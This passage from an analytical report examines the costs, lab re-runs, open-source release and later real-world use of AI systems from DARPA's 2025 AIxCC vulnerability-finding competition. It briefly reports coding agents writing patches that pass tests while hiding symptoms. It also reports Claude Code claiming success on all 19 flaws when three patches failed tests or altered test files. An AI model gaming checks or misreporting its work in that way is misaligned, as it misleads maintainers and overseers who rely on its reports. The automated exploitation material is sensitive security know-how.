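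The two sums also pay for different things. Companies pay bounties for real flaws that they consider security problems, and generally pay the most for severe flaws that have been shown to be exploitable. Teams in the competition only had to trigger a crash, mostly from flaws that the organisers had planted. The closest equivalent to a bounty is the cost per flaw proved, which was between $940 and $2,690 for every team except Lacrosse. That is well within DARPA's range for bounties, even though it excludes development costs.

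Bounties can also understate the cost of finding vulnerabilities. Hunters who find nothing aren't paid, so the total a programme pays may be much less than the value of the time people spend on it. A bounty also doesn't usually cover a patch, which the competition's spending did.

Human labour is a better comparison for repair. Axios and Nextgov reported that $152 is far less than human labour costs, but neither gave a figure for that labour. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* puts the engineering effort at 6 to 40 hours per vulnerability. At $125 an hour, this is $750 to $5,000. The top three teams' costs per correct patch, from $1,590 to $3,330, fall in the middle of that range.

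This comparison somewhat overstates the relative cost of the systems, because their total includes finding the flaw, whereas the engineer's hours probably start after somebody has reported it. The estimate of $360 to $490 for patching alone is below the whole range. Automated repair may well be cheaper than an engineer, but perhaps only by a factor of two to ten, and every hour spent reviewing the result reduces the saving.

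### Spreading the build cost over many findings

How much the build cost matters depends on how often somebody uses the system:

cost per finding = run cost per finding + (build cost ÷ number of findings)

The example below uses Trail of Bits' run cost of about $1,400 per flaw proved. The middle build cost, $2 million, is close to the earlier labour estimate for Trail of Bits' team. The other two build costs are round numbers near the base cases for a small and a large team.

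| Findings | $1 million build | $2 million build | $5 million build | Downloaded system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $21,400 | $41,400 | $101,400 | $1,400 |
| 1,000 | $2,400 | $3,400 | $6,400 | $1,400 |
| 10,000 | $1,500 | $1,600 | $1,900 | $1,400 |

The final belongs in the top row, since no system found more than 43 flaws. At that scale, the build accounts for nearly all of the cost, and a difference of a few hundred dollars in the run cost is irrelevant. With a $2 million build, the build and run costs are equal at about 1,400 findings. The bottom row assumes 10,000 findings, which is about nine years' work for OSS-Fuzz, the largest project of this kind. Kim and colleagues write that it has found over 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016.

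The last column assumes that a downloaded system works as well for a new user as it did for its builders and that setting it up costs nothing. Setup time belongs in the build cost, but even a month of an engineer's time at $20,000 would add only $400 per finding in the top row.

The example's weakest assumption is that the run cost stays at $1,400. A system that scans the same software repeatedly will run out of easy flaws. At $14,400 per flaw, the cost of a real flaw in the final, total run costs would exceed a $2 million build cost after about 140 findings. Downloading a finished system would then save less than it appears to in the table. Over 1,000 findings, the user would pay $14,400 per flaw, compared with $16,400 for the team that built the system.

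## Laboratory re-runs: how far simple tools and general coding agents get

Spending a million dollars or more to build a system makes sense only if something cheaper could not have done the same job. The final doesn't show whether it could have, because when a system missed a flaw, the surviving logs rarely show whether its technique was too weak or it hit an operational problem such as a full disk. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran three simple methods on the 63 planted vulnerabilities under laboratory conditions, to see which flaws any competent system should have been able to handle.

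### Three simple methods under ideal conditions

The laboratory tests used plain parallel fuzzing to find flaws, with 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours. They used two agents to repair flaws. MultiRetrieval, which comes from Atlantis, is a minimal loop that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available to the finalists and whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final's challenges existed. Each method had three runs, and a flaw counted as solved if any run solved it.

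| Method | Task | Flaws solved, of 63 | Cost of all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel fuzzing | Find | 34 | 8,906 CPU-hours |
| MultiRetrieval | Repair | 31 | $222 in model fees and a week of expert checking |
| Claude Code | Repair | 33 | $120 in model fees and a week of expert checking |

The fuzzing used little computing compared with the final, where Team Atlanta planned to use 18,000 core-hours on a single challenge. Computing for OpenSSF's *CRSBench*, a later test suite for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities, cost about four cents per CPU-hour. At that price, the fuzzing would have cost about $360, or $11 per flaw found.

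Model fees were $7 per correct patch for MultiRetrieval and $4 for Claude Code. If Team Atlanta's spending followed its plans, Atlantis used about $240 in model fees per correct patch in the final. The experts' time was the main expense. At the $20,000 a month assumed earlier for an experienced engineer, a week costs about $4,600, nearly forty times Claude Code's total fees.

The conditions were much easier than in the final. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw. The two patching agents received a working PoV and a crash report for every flaw, so they could attempt repairs that a competing system would never have reached. They also didn't have to share machines with dozens of other challenges or sort out duplicate crashes. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer fuzzing or better sample files would probably have found more than 34 flaws.

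Fuzzing found 30 of 40 flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Java programs often expect structured input such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the planted Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. In addition, the sample files that OSS-Fuzz supplies for Java projects are poorer than those for C.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

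For 53 of the 63 flaws, Claude Code produced a patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. MultiRetrieval did so for 57. These are success rates of 84 and 90 per cent, but experts who read the code found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38 per cent) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46 per cent) were wrong. An automatic evaluation would therefore have ranked MultiRetrieval first, although it produced 31 correct patches to Claude Code's 33.

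Some wrong patches hide the crash without removing its cause. Several planted flaws in PDFBox made the program loop forever on certain documents, and the agents often added a fixed limit on how many times the loop could run. The limit stops the program from hanging but leaves the underlying mistake in place, and it could also cut short the processing of a large, legitimate document.

Other patches remove the flaw but change what the program does. In the image library libavif, one patch prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels that the colour conversion depends on. The project's tests didn't catch this. In Commons Compress, a patch rewrote a symbolic link when it should only have checked where the link pointed.

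A few patches added new bugs. One in shadowsocks contained an extra `break` statement that made part of the encoding code unreachable. In Mongoose, a web server library, the agents patched the wrong files. Mongoose combines its source files into one large file for compiling, but crash reports still name the original files, so the agents repaired those instead.

The two leading systems did better in the final, where 16 per cent of Atlantis's 37 patches and 21 per cent of Buttercup's 24 were wrong. The samples are small, and part of the difference may be due to easier flaws, because the systems submitted patches mostly for flaws they had managed to find, whereas the laboratory agents attempted all 63. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tested each patch against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review its own work, all of which a smaller system than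 Atlantis could do.

Purpose-built systems could also do worse than the simple agents. Theori had 68 per cent of its patches rejected and FuzzingBrain 77 per cent, partly because both submitted too many duplicates. Sheng and colleagues later traced some of FuzzingBrain's rejections to a missing parameter in one function call, which made its patch checks crash silently, so the system submitted many patches without testing them against known PoVs.

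### What the purpose-built systems added

Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that plain fuzzing had missed. Together they found 22 such flaws, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans.

Most of this gain probably came from language models. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain combined fairly basic fuzzing with models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Models are also easier to obtain than a better fuzzing engine, because anyone can rent a model, while building an engine takes specialists. The teams still had to write the prompts, tools and filters that made the models useful.

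The repair results overlap less neatly. The seven teams patched 43 planted flaws and the two simple agents patched 36, with 27 patched by both. For several of the 16 that only the teams patched, an agent had written a plausible but wrong patch. The teams missed nine that the agents patched, in some cases probably because the teams' systems never found a PoV or ran out of time. In the final, Atlantis failed to patch one Wireshark flaw that one of its own agents, MultiRetrieval, was easily capable of patching. Eleven flaws went unpatched by both the teams and the agents.

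### Whether simple methods would have placed in the top three

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied these simple methods reliably would have finished in the top three. They don't give a calculation, but we can make a rough one from the scores. Trail of Bits averaged 1.9 points per PoV and 8.7 points per correct patch with its bundle. At those rates, 34 PoVs would have earned about 64 points, and the system would have needed 17 correct patches to pass Theori's 210.7 points and take third place. Claude Code repaired 52 per cent of all the flaws, and the same share of those 34 would be about 18.

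That is barely enough, before any deductions for wrong patches. The true overlap could be higher, because flaws that are easy to find are often easy to repair. For example, the five buffer overflows in shadowsocks need only a standard length check.

Pooling three runs, however, makes the agents look better than they would in a competition. In OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found 63 per cent of flaws in a typical trial but 80 per cent when a success in any of three trials counted. A plain fuzzer found 25 and 26 per cent. If pooling helped Claude Code's repairs as much as it helped the Opus agent find flaws, a single run would have fixed about 14 of the 34 flaws and finished fourth. A competitor could afford to run the agent three times, but would have no expert to pick the correct patch.

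Not knowing which harness to fuzz would have been a smaller problem. The 48 scored challenges had roughly 780 harnesses, counting a project's harnesses once for each of its challenges. Fuzzing each one for six hours on 16 cores would take about 75,000 core-hours and cost around $3,000, a small part of the $85,000 each team could spend on computing.

Reliability is the harder condition to meet. Most of the finalists had serious breakdowns despite a year or more of work, which is partly why third place was within reach. Even FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day, according to Sheng and colleagues, who suspect a crash but lost the logs that could confirm it.

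The claim is therefore plausible, but it doesn't mean that a novice with a fuzzer and Claude Code could have placed third. The experiment removed most of the work that made the competition hard, and both its fuzzing setup and MultiRetrieval came from the winning system. The result still suggests that a builder with limited money should spend it on making simple methods dependable before adding elaborate ones.

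### Repairing the same flaws with newer models

Language models have improved a good deal since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the repair experiment on the same 63 flaws. It tested ten combinations of five newer models and four agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model search files, edit code and run tests. The agents used default settings and no special prompts. For each flaw, an agent received the PoV and crash log and had three attempts, with error messages after each failure. Team Atlanta then read all 630 resulting patches.

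The best 2026 combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in 2025. The real improvement is probably larger, because each 2026 combination had only one run, while the 2025 figure pools three.

The best agents now repaired 71 per cent of the flaws they were given. In the final, Atlantis found 43 flaws and earned points for 31 patches, a ratio of 72 per cent. About 80 per cent of the best agents' plausible patches were correct, between Buttercup's 79 per cent and Atlantis's 84. Within eight months of the final, a general agent with no security engineering had roughly caught up with the best purpose-built systems at repair, provided somebody else supplied the PoV.

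The model mattered more than the framework. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 clearly improved results, while changing the framework usually made a difference of only a few patches. GitHub's Copilot, running another company's model, often did better than that company's own coding tool. This weakens the argument that good patches come from expert design of the surrounding software.

Wrong patches remained common. Depending on the combination, 20 to 40 per cent of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by type, with some patches counted more than once:

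| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 |
| Hides the symptom and leaves the cause | 38 |
| Adds a check that is too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relies on an unsuitable function or type | 15 |
| Uses the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

In one Wireshark challenge, for instance, many agents kept using the packet length given in the packet itself, even though an attacker can set that number to anything. A correct repair depends on knowing which of the program's numbers can be trusted.

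Running several agents and having a model choose among their patches helped. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent, and three candidates worked about as well as ten. Better patches are therefore cheap to obtain, but someone still has to check them because the model can make mistakes too.

A smaller comparison reached a similar result. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, tested patching tools on 19 Java flaws from the competition's delta scans. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, repaired 16, while the best purpose-built patchers repaired 13 with far fewer tokens. Claude Code reported success on all 19, but the researchers ran the tests themselves and found that three of its patches failed the tests or altered the test files. They did not have experts review the other 16,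 so some may also be wrong.

Some purpose-built patchers still do very well. Kim and colleagues report that PATCHISLAND, Atlantis's patching component, repaired 84 of 92 flaws in internal tests, 29 per cent more than Buttercup. *Prism* (2026), a patcher that divides the work among several teams of agents, repaired 77 of 92 and beat the tools in its comparison by at least 27 percentage points. Its advantage was large on flaws where the crash report doesn't mention the code that needs changing. Both results come from the systems' builders. PATCHISLAND's success rate fell from 91 per cent in internal tests to 72 per cent in the final, where organisers inspected the patches by hand. General agents have since reached a similar level on CRSBench's larger set of flaws. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each succeeded in 86 to 87 per cent of repair trials, at about a dollar per trial, though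 again with only automatic checks.

### Finding the flaws as well

In most of these repair experiments, the agent started with a PoV, so the results don't show how well it could find flaws. Sheng and colleagues on the FuzzingBrain team tried to measure both finding and patching with a public leaderboard. They ran their system on 36 challenges from the practice rounds, using only one language model at a time. Every run had one machine and one hour, and the system was told which harness could trigger the flaw. FuzzingBrain's announcement describes large gaps between models, with some better at PoVs and others at patches, but gives no figures. The leaderboard is useful for choosing a model, but it can't show whether the purpose-built system is necessary, because every model runs inside it.

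CRSBench comes closer to answering that. Its challenges include both competition flaws and new ones written by Team Atlanta, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026). In one experiment, general coding agents were given the same instructions and had to find and then repair 51 flaws from the final. Each agent had three trials per flaw, and one success was enough. The last column below shows the model fees for all the trials divided by the number of flaws repaired.

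| Model | Found, of 51 | Found and repaired | Fees per trial | Fees per repaired flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 42 | $9.52 | $35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43 | 35 | $1.73 | $8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 29 | $1.55 | $8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 28 | $1.15 | $6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 16 | $0.91 | $9 |

Atlantis found about 37 planted flaws in the final, so Claude Opus 4.6 would be ahead even if it had failed on all 12 flaws left out of this experiment. The model's 42 repairs passed only automatic checks. If a fifth of them were wrong, as with the best agents in Team Atlanta's study, about 34 would be correct, still more than Atlantis's 31.

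The cost also fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than $60 per repaired flaw, including at most about $24 for computing if every trial used its full time. Theori, the cheapest team in the final by this measure, spent $1,590 per correct patch.

Some of that saving comes from easier conditions. The agents had a separate trial for each flaw, with a working build already prepared, and spent nothing on code where the organisers had planted no flaws. Newer models might also have seen descriptions of the flaws during training. CRSBench restricts access to its data and includes marker strings that would reveal whether a model had trained on it, but neither measure applies to what others have published about the final. Even so, the purpose-built systems would look competitive only if these advantages accounted for a more than twentyfold difference in cost.

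Fuzzing adds less than it did in 2025. Of the 304 flaws in CRSBench's discovery test, a plain fuzzer found 80 and an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found 244, including 74 of the fuzzer's 80. Running the two together found 12 of the 54 flaws that both had missed when run separately. The pattern was similar in FuzzingBrain's earlier practice rounds, where its models produced nearly all of its PoVs and its fuzzer only one or two.

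Discovery is now the harder and more expensive step for these agents. In the 51-flaw experiment, the models' success at finding flaws ranged from 45 to 92 per cent, and they repaired 70 to 94 per cent of those they found. Finding a flaw also cost several times as much in model fees as repairing it. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also identifies discovery as the main bottleneck on other software. Cheap models are catching up too. In Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests models on finding and patching security bugs, a model costing five cents per test scored 75 per cent in November 2026, five points behind the leader, which cost $3.66 per test.

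## The open-source release and later use on real software

Labour was the largest cost of building these systems, and DARPA wanted other people to benefit from that work without paying for it again. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) allowed a team that did well in the semifinal to collect its $2 million and enter the final only if it agreed to publish the code for both its semifinal and final systems, including any models it had trained for them. Each team had to use a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Such licences must let anyone, including attackers, run, change and sell the code for any purpose.

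Finalists also had to give DARPA everything needed to build and run their systems. They had two weeks after the final to publish their code, and DARPA could release it for any team that missed the deadline.

The rule let teams keep a good deal of work private. It did not apply to the roughly 35 teams that lost in the semifinal, even if they had won one of the $1 million awards for small businesses. Finalists could also withhold anything they had owned before the competition began in March 2024, as well as commercial products that their systems relied on. The most important of those products are the language models, which a new user has to rent separately.

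Four systems became open source on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the results: Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell. Carney's timetable scheduled FuzzingBrain for 10 August and BugBuster and Lacrosse for 24 August. The challenges, the organisers' own software and the competition data were due in October, after maintainers had been told about the real flaws in their projects.

DARPA's *Open Source Archive* now links to the semifinal and final code of all seven finalist teams. It also includes the challenges, the interface through which systems received their tasks, and the program that computed scores from the competition's logs. A new team can therefore practice with the same material the finalists used. The archive also includes SHERPA, which uses a model to write harnesses for code that handles an attacker's input. Kudu Dynamics developed SHERPA alongside the competition.

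### Why outsiders could not simply run the code

In March 2026, seven months after the first releases, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues) examined the seven codebases and judged all the systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams. Each depended on the Azure environment used in the final, which no longer existed. Atlantis needs more than 20 rented machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage, and during a run it sends commands to Azure to add or remove machines. A newcomer with an Azure account would still have to reconstruct a setup that only its builders had ever operated.

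The systems' components were also hard to reuse separately. If Atlantis had the better fuzzer and Buttercup the better patcher, a researcher would have to rewrite one of them inside the other system to combine them. Every team had written its own code for tracking model fees, rebuilding patched programs and replaying PoVs, so anyone comparing several systems would have to learn and maintain several versions of code that did the same jobs.

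The comparison by Chin and colleagues shows how much the systems differed in this respect. A container is a sealed package that holds a program and the other software it needs.

| System | Containers to build | How to run it on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 9 or more | No way provided |
| Buttercup | 14 or more | Standalone version |
| RoboDuck | 1 | Standalone version |
| FuzzingBrain | 4 | Standalone version |
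| Artiphishell | 53 | Instructions for local use |
| BugBuster | 16 | No way provided |
| Lacrosse | 3 or more | No way provided |

The claim that all seven systems are largely unusable holds for the code the teams submitted to the final, but not for everything they published afterwards, since three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had written instructions. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) corrected the claim to "the majority" of the systems in the version they presented at the USENIX WOOT conference in August. That matches the table if Artiphishell's instructions don't count as a usable release.

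Most of these researchers had worked on Atlantis, one of the least portable systems, and were introducing a framework meant to solve the problem, so they had some reason to describe the problem starkly. But Trail of Bits had also warned at the announcement that its own competition code "isn't terribly user friendly", and upkeep of the seven released systems has been poor since. Chin's slides for a 2026 talk, also titled *OSS-CRS*, list two as archived, three as showing no activity and two as active.

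This kind of software goes out of date quickly if no one maintains it, because model suppliers change their interfaces and retire old models. Each team's code for choosing models and tracking their cost then needs updating. The configuration for one part of Atlantis names nine models that were already old by the end of 2026, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge is a discouraging precedent for reusing whole systems. Its systems were built around that competition's binary format and scoring interface, so their code needed substantial changes to be useful on ordinary software. Expertise and individual components lasted longer. Lacrosse, which entered a modernised version of an older system, came last in the 2025 final, while several veterans of the 2016 competition did well with systems they had written from scratch.

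### Buttercup on a laptop

Buttercup is the clearest case of a finalist making its system easy to try. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), the standalone version needs 8 processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory, 100 gigabytes of disk space and an account with at least one AI model provider. The user can set a spending limit. A few commands install the system and run it on a sample project with a planted flaw, which it finds and repairs in less than ten minutes. Brown told OpenSSF that $100 of account credit was enough for a demonstration.

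An ordinary project must first be put into the OSS-Fuzz format, with a working build and at least one harness. A laptop does far less fuzzing than the machines that Trail of Bits rented for $18,500 in the final, though organisations can still run Buttercup on many machines. Trail of Bits has not published a test of how much the laptop version finds on real software.

The company maintains only this version. The competition versions remain available as a record of what it submitted.

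### How OSS-CRS works

OSS-CRS takes a more general approach, providing the common plumbing so that a team only has to supply the part that finds or repairs flaws. It works with any project in the OSS-Fuzz format, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. The user writes one configuration file that names the systems to run and gives each a number of processor cores, an amount of memory and a budget in dollars for model fees. Three commands then do the work:

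1. `prepare` builds the containers with each system's tools. They contain nothing specific to the project under test, so the user can keep them for the next one.
2. `build-target` compiles the project in whatever ways the chosen systems need, for example with a sanitizer or with markers that record which code an input reaches.
3. `run` starts all the systems and lets them work until the time limit.

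Every request to a language model passes through a single gateway. Each system has its own key, and the gateway blocks further requests once that system has spent its budget. Chin and colleagues, citing Theori's published code, warn that a run without such controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour. The gateway also translates model names, so an operator can replace a retired model by editing the configuration instead of the system's code.

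The systems share their work only through OSS-CRS, which copies test inputs, PoVs and patches from each system's folder to the others and discards exact duplicates. One team's agent can repair a crash that another team's fuzzer found, and if one system breaks down, the others can keep using what it has already shared. This would have limited the effect of the kind of failure that stopped Lacrosse in the final.

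OSS-CRS keeps a snapshot of the compiled project for testing patches. When an agent proposes a patch, OSS-CRS applies it to the snapshot, recompiles the affected parts, replays the proof of vulnerability (PoV) and runs the project's tests, so the agent's developers don't have to write code to build the projects it patches.

OSS-CRS doesn't supply harnesses for projects outside OSS-Fuzz. As of March 2026, Chin and colleagues also hadn't measured whether several systems together find more bugs than the best one alone, given the same resources.

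### Moving Atlantis to one machine

To test the framework, the researchers moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules onto it. They described each module in a configuration file, replaced calls to the competition's servers, and changed how each module compiled its target. They also split the setup so that they could reuse the slow parts. Assumptions about installed tools and folder layouts had held in the competition but often failed on other projects.

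The module for both C and Java took about 3 person-days, the C module took more than 4, and the Java module took about 1. At the $20,000 a month assumed earlier for an experienced engineer, eight days of work cost about $7,400, compared with the base estimate of $4.83 million for building Atlantis.

That comparison makes the port look easier than it was. Most of the people doing it already knew Atlantis well, and they say the job required understanding its internal architecture. The eight days also exclude the development of OSS-CRS, and nobody has published what that cost. They left out concolic execution because it caused compatibility problems on other projects. It had contributed only 1.7 per cent of Atlantis's results in the competition, so users lose little. But the low figure also suggests that one of the most specialised parts of the winning system was not worth what it cost to build.

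The only repair module in the March version was a wrapper around Claude Code that took about one person-day to add. It served mainly to show that the framework could handle repairs, so its inclusion isn't evidence of how good the team's own agents were. Given the laboratory results with general coding agents, it was still a sensible starting point for new users.

The researchers then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects ranging from 3,000 to 1.96 million lines of code. Some were new to fuzzing and others had been fuzzed for years. Each run had 16 cores, 24 hours and at most $50 for model fees. The researchers reported 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not responded to the other six.

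If each project had one run, the model fees came to at most $400. The 3,072 core-hours of processor time would cost about $120 at the four cents an hour used earlier. Each reported bug cost about $50 to find, or $130 if we count only the four that maintainers had accepted. The final cost about $14,400 per real flaw, though that figure includes the search for planted ones. The small runs still suggest that a patient user can find real bugs for far less.

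Labor would account for most of the remaining cost. The researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to maintainers. If an engineer spent four hours on each finding at $125 an hour, the review would cost ten times as much as the run.

Later counts differ. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, credits Team Atlanta with using OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and U-Boot, a program that starts many embedded devices. The August conference version of Chin and colleagues' paper reports only 7 bugs in 6 projects, one of high severity. Chin and colleagues don't explain the difference in their abstract. Maintainers may have rejected some of the six reports pending in March, or reviewers may have asked for a stricter count. If the 7 bugs came from the same eight runs, the machine cost would still be only about $75 per bug.

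The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, accepted OSS-CRS in April 2026 as a "sandbox" project, the foundation's stage for young software. According to Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community*, sandbox projects receive mentoring, regular meetings and publicity. By August, components from every finalist's system ran on OSS-CRS. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, and Woeste reports that it has accepted a third tool from the competition.

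### What the release saved a second builder

Researchers are the best-documented beneficiaries of the release so far. The laboratory tests of simple methods used an agent from Atlantis, and the CRSBench test suite draws partly on the competition's challenges. The challenges may be more useful than the code to developers of new systems, because they don't depend on a particular cloud and they come with known answers, which let developers check cheaply whether a change has helped.

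There is much less evidence that outsiders have used the complete systems. The finalists made almost all the published finds on real software, using their own systems or parts of them. About a month after the release, Brown told OpenSSF that Trail of Bits had accepted a few tiny outside contributions to Buttercup. Others may have succeeded without reporting it, since companies that use the code internally would have little reason to announce it and attackers would have none.

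The earlier comparison of building with downloading assumed that setup cost nothing, but a more realistic estimate depends on the system. Setting up Buttercup may take a day or two if the target already has harnesses. Setting up the original Atlantis could take an expert weeks or months, though a user can now start from the OSS-CRS version. Even three months at $20,000 a month would be about one per cent of the base estimate for building Atlantis. The release therefore saved a second builder most of the labour, but the remaining work still needed a capable person.

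The saving also shrinks as general coding agents improve, because a newcomer can use one of them in place of Atlantis's patching code.

### A second prize, for real flaws

When DARPA announced the winners, it also set aside $1.4 million for using the systems on software that matters to critical infrastructure. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000. The teams proposed open-source projects to examine, and DARPA reviewed the proposals and followed how the teams dealt with maintainers. According to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by the time the hunt ended in March 2026. The projects included Android, Linux, the database engine SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000.

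That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. Cybersecurity Dive describes $10,000 as the most a team could earn per project, which is hard to reconcile with the total. Reaching that total would take at least 83 awards, so an average of nearly three teams would have had to earn the full amount on each of some 30 projects. More likely, $10,000 was the payment for each vulnerability. In that case, a team could be paid for up to 20 vulnerabilities under the $200,000 limit, and the average was about 12.

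Finding a flaw may have cost much more or less than the $10,000 reward. A team interested only in money would stop when the next flaw cost more than $10,000 to find, but these teams also wanted publicity, research results and a test of their systems. The $570,000 may have been left over because teams ran out of time or chose to work on projects outside the scheme, rather than because flaws had become too expensive to find.

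Three teams' own totals give a fuller picture of the period, though they may overlap with the 83 and with one another:

| Team | Reported | What maintainers had done |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | Confirmed 43, of which 36 fixed |
| Team Atlanta, with OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | Fixed 9, confirmed 8 more |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in and around the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere | – |

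FuzzingBrain published the largest of these totals, despite its small team. It tested its targets between October 2025 and February 2026, usually fuzzing each for 20 hours or more. A model wrote the harnesses. The team says writing them by hand for 26 projects would have taken weeks. The lack of harnesses had been one of the larger obstacles to using the systems outside the competition.

A harness written by a model may call a function in a way that no real program would, and any resulting crash is the harness's fault. FuzzingBrain therefore checks that each harness works correctly, calls the library as its developers intended, uses a realistic entry point and doesn't create an artificial security problem. It gives its rate of false reports as below 5 per cent, but the true rate could be higher because 19 reports are unconfirmed. Function names such as `fuzz_array` suggest that two of its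 six findings in the printing system CUPS are in fuzzing code.

Some of the other findings go beyond what the competition rewarded. A flaw in curl could let a program reuse a connection without proper authentication, and another flaw could send CUPS users to the wrong site during login. Neither kind of flaw normally causes a crash. FuzzingBrain has not published the campaign's cost.

### How maintainers received the reports

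The teams were approaching maintainers at a bad time. In January 2026 the curl project ended its bug bounty after a flood of unchecked AI-written reports. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had objected when Google sent them valid bugs without patches. They called these "CVE slop", after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Chin and colleagues present their approach as an answer to both complaints, because each finding comes with a PoV and a patch that has passed automatic tests.

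The responses to FuzzingBrain's reports support part of that argument. Apache Avro, the text-conversion library simdutf and CUPS fixed bugs within days, and in February 2026 curl accepted a report from the team weeks after closing its bug bounty. The team found that bugs were fixed fastest when a clear report included a small reproducing input and a proposed patch. But maintainers still need time to review a patch. Those of BlueZ, which handles Bluetooth on Linux, had fixed none of five reported flaws, and two in the BusyBox toolkit were also awaiting fixes.

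Some real findings from the final were not security problems by their projects' own standards, so Woeste recommended that such systems read a project's documentation before reporting anything. She also described avoidable confusion that arose because teams had given some projects their new harnesses before the engineers finished checking. The harnesses probably led those projects to find and fix the same bugs independently.

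OpenSSF now plans to have people check AI findings and patches before they reach maintainers. Diecks justifies this with Team Atlanta's finding that many patches pass every automatic test but are still wrong. This would spare maintainers the review, but a foundation would have to fund it or volunteers would have to donate the time.

There is still little direct testimony from maintainers about these particular systems. The engineers' organisation asked the affected projects about their experience, but Woeste doesn't report their answers.

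### Adapting the systems for infrastructure operators

The competition systems were built to find planted flaws for a scoring program. To serve customers, the teams had to adapt them to real flaws, produce reports that people could read, and accept software that wasn't in the competition's format, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trail of Bits went furthest, building an entirely new system to examine medical devices with the US Department of Health and Human Services. The devices' software usually comes as binaries, without the source code that Buttercup needs, and binaries are much harder for language models to interpret. Brown says the project has led to many fixes, and it is the best example so far of the competition's expertise reaching critical infrastructure. Its success depended on a second round of development, even though the competition code was free.

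Few other operators have done the same. Tyler Nighswander of Theori said his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations, even though DARPA had made introductions and briefed industry councils. Some organisations didn't understand how the system would work in their environment, and some thought their own security staff were enough. Others were interested but couldn't get permission, which Nighswander called the biggest limitation.

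None of these reasons concerns the price of the software or the cost of running it, so making the systems cheaper would do little for operators who can't get approval. Many also run customised equipment on which they struggle to test any patch. Carney says that conversations with operators are mostly about the systems' ability to check a repair. Meanwhile, operators benefit indirectly when teams fix open-source components that their suppliers build into devices.

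### Commercial successors

Theori has turned its work into a commercial product, Xint, and sells assessments to businesses. The company says Xint has found flaws in Redis, the databases PostgreSQL and MariaDB, Python, Linux and the core of Apple's operating systems. DARPA required teams to publish only their semifinal and final systems, so Theori can keep later improvements private. Anyone can download RoboDuck as it stood in the summer of 2025, but Theori's customers pay for the current system and for people who know how to run it.

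Team Atlanta is also pursuing a business that would check smart contracts, the programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Kim described those plans in an interview with OpenSSF, where he also said he intends to connect Atlantis to OSS-Fuzz. Trail of Bits has decided not to sell Buttercup because doing so would fundamentally change the company, its research director Trent Brunson told Cybersecurity Dive. The company concentrates on open-source software instead.

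Brunson also argues that the finalists' tools are much cheaper than searching for flaws with a leading AI company's model, on which a business might spend $50,000 or $75,000 without noticing. He is comparing a system with a spending limit to a model used without one. Buttercup also runs on models from these companies, and the models accounted for more than half of its bill in the final. Dividing the work carefully can save tokens, but a customer could also set a spending limit on a general agent, and neither Brunson nor Theori has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same code with the same budget.

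## Later pipelines built on stronger models

Evaluating Brunson's claim also requires knowing what a careful user pays to search real software with a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such figures in 2026. In their searches, the models also turned many of the flaws into working exploits, a step beyond the competition.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a one-paragraph prompt

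Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. At first it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before similar models became common. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they searched for flaws with it. Their scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and directs its work, was far simpler than any finalist's system:

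1. The researchers put a project's source code and a running copy of the program in a container with no internet connection.
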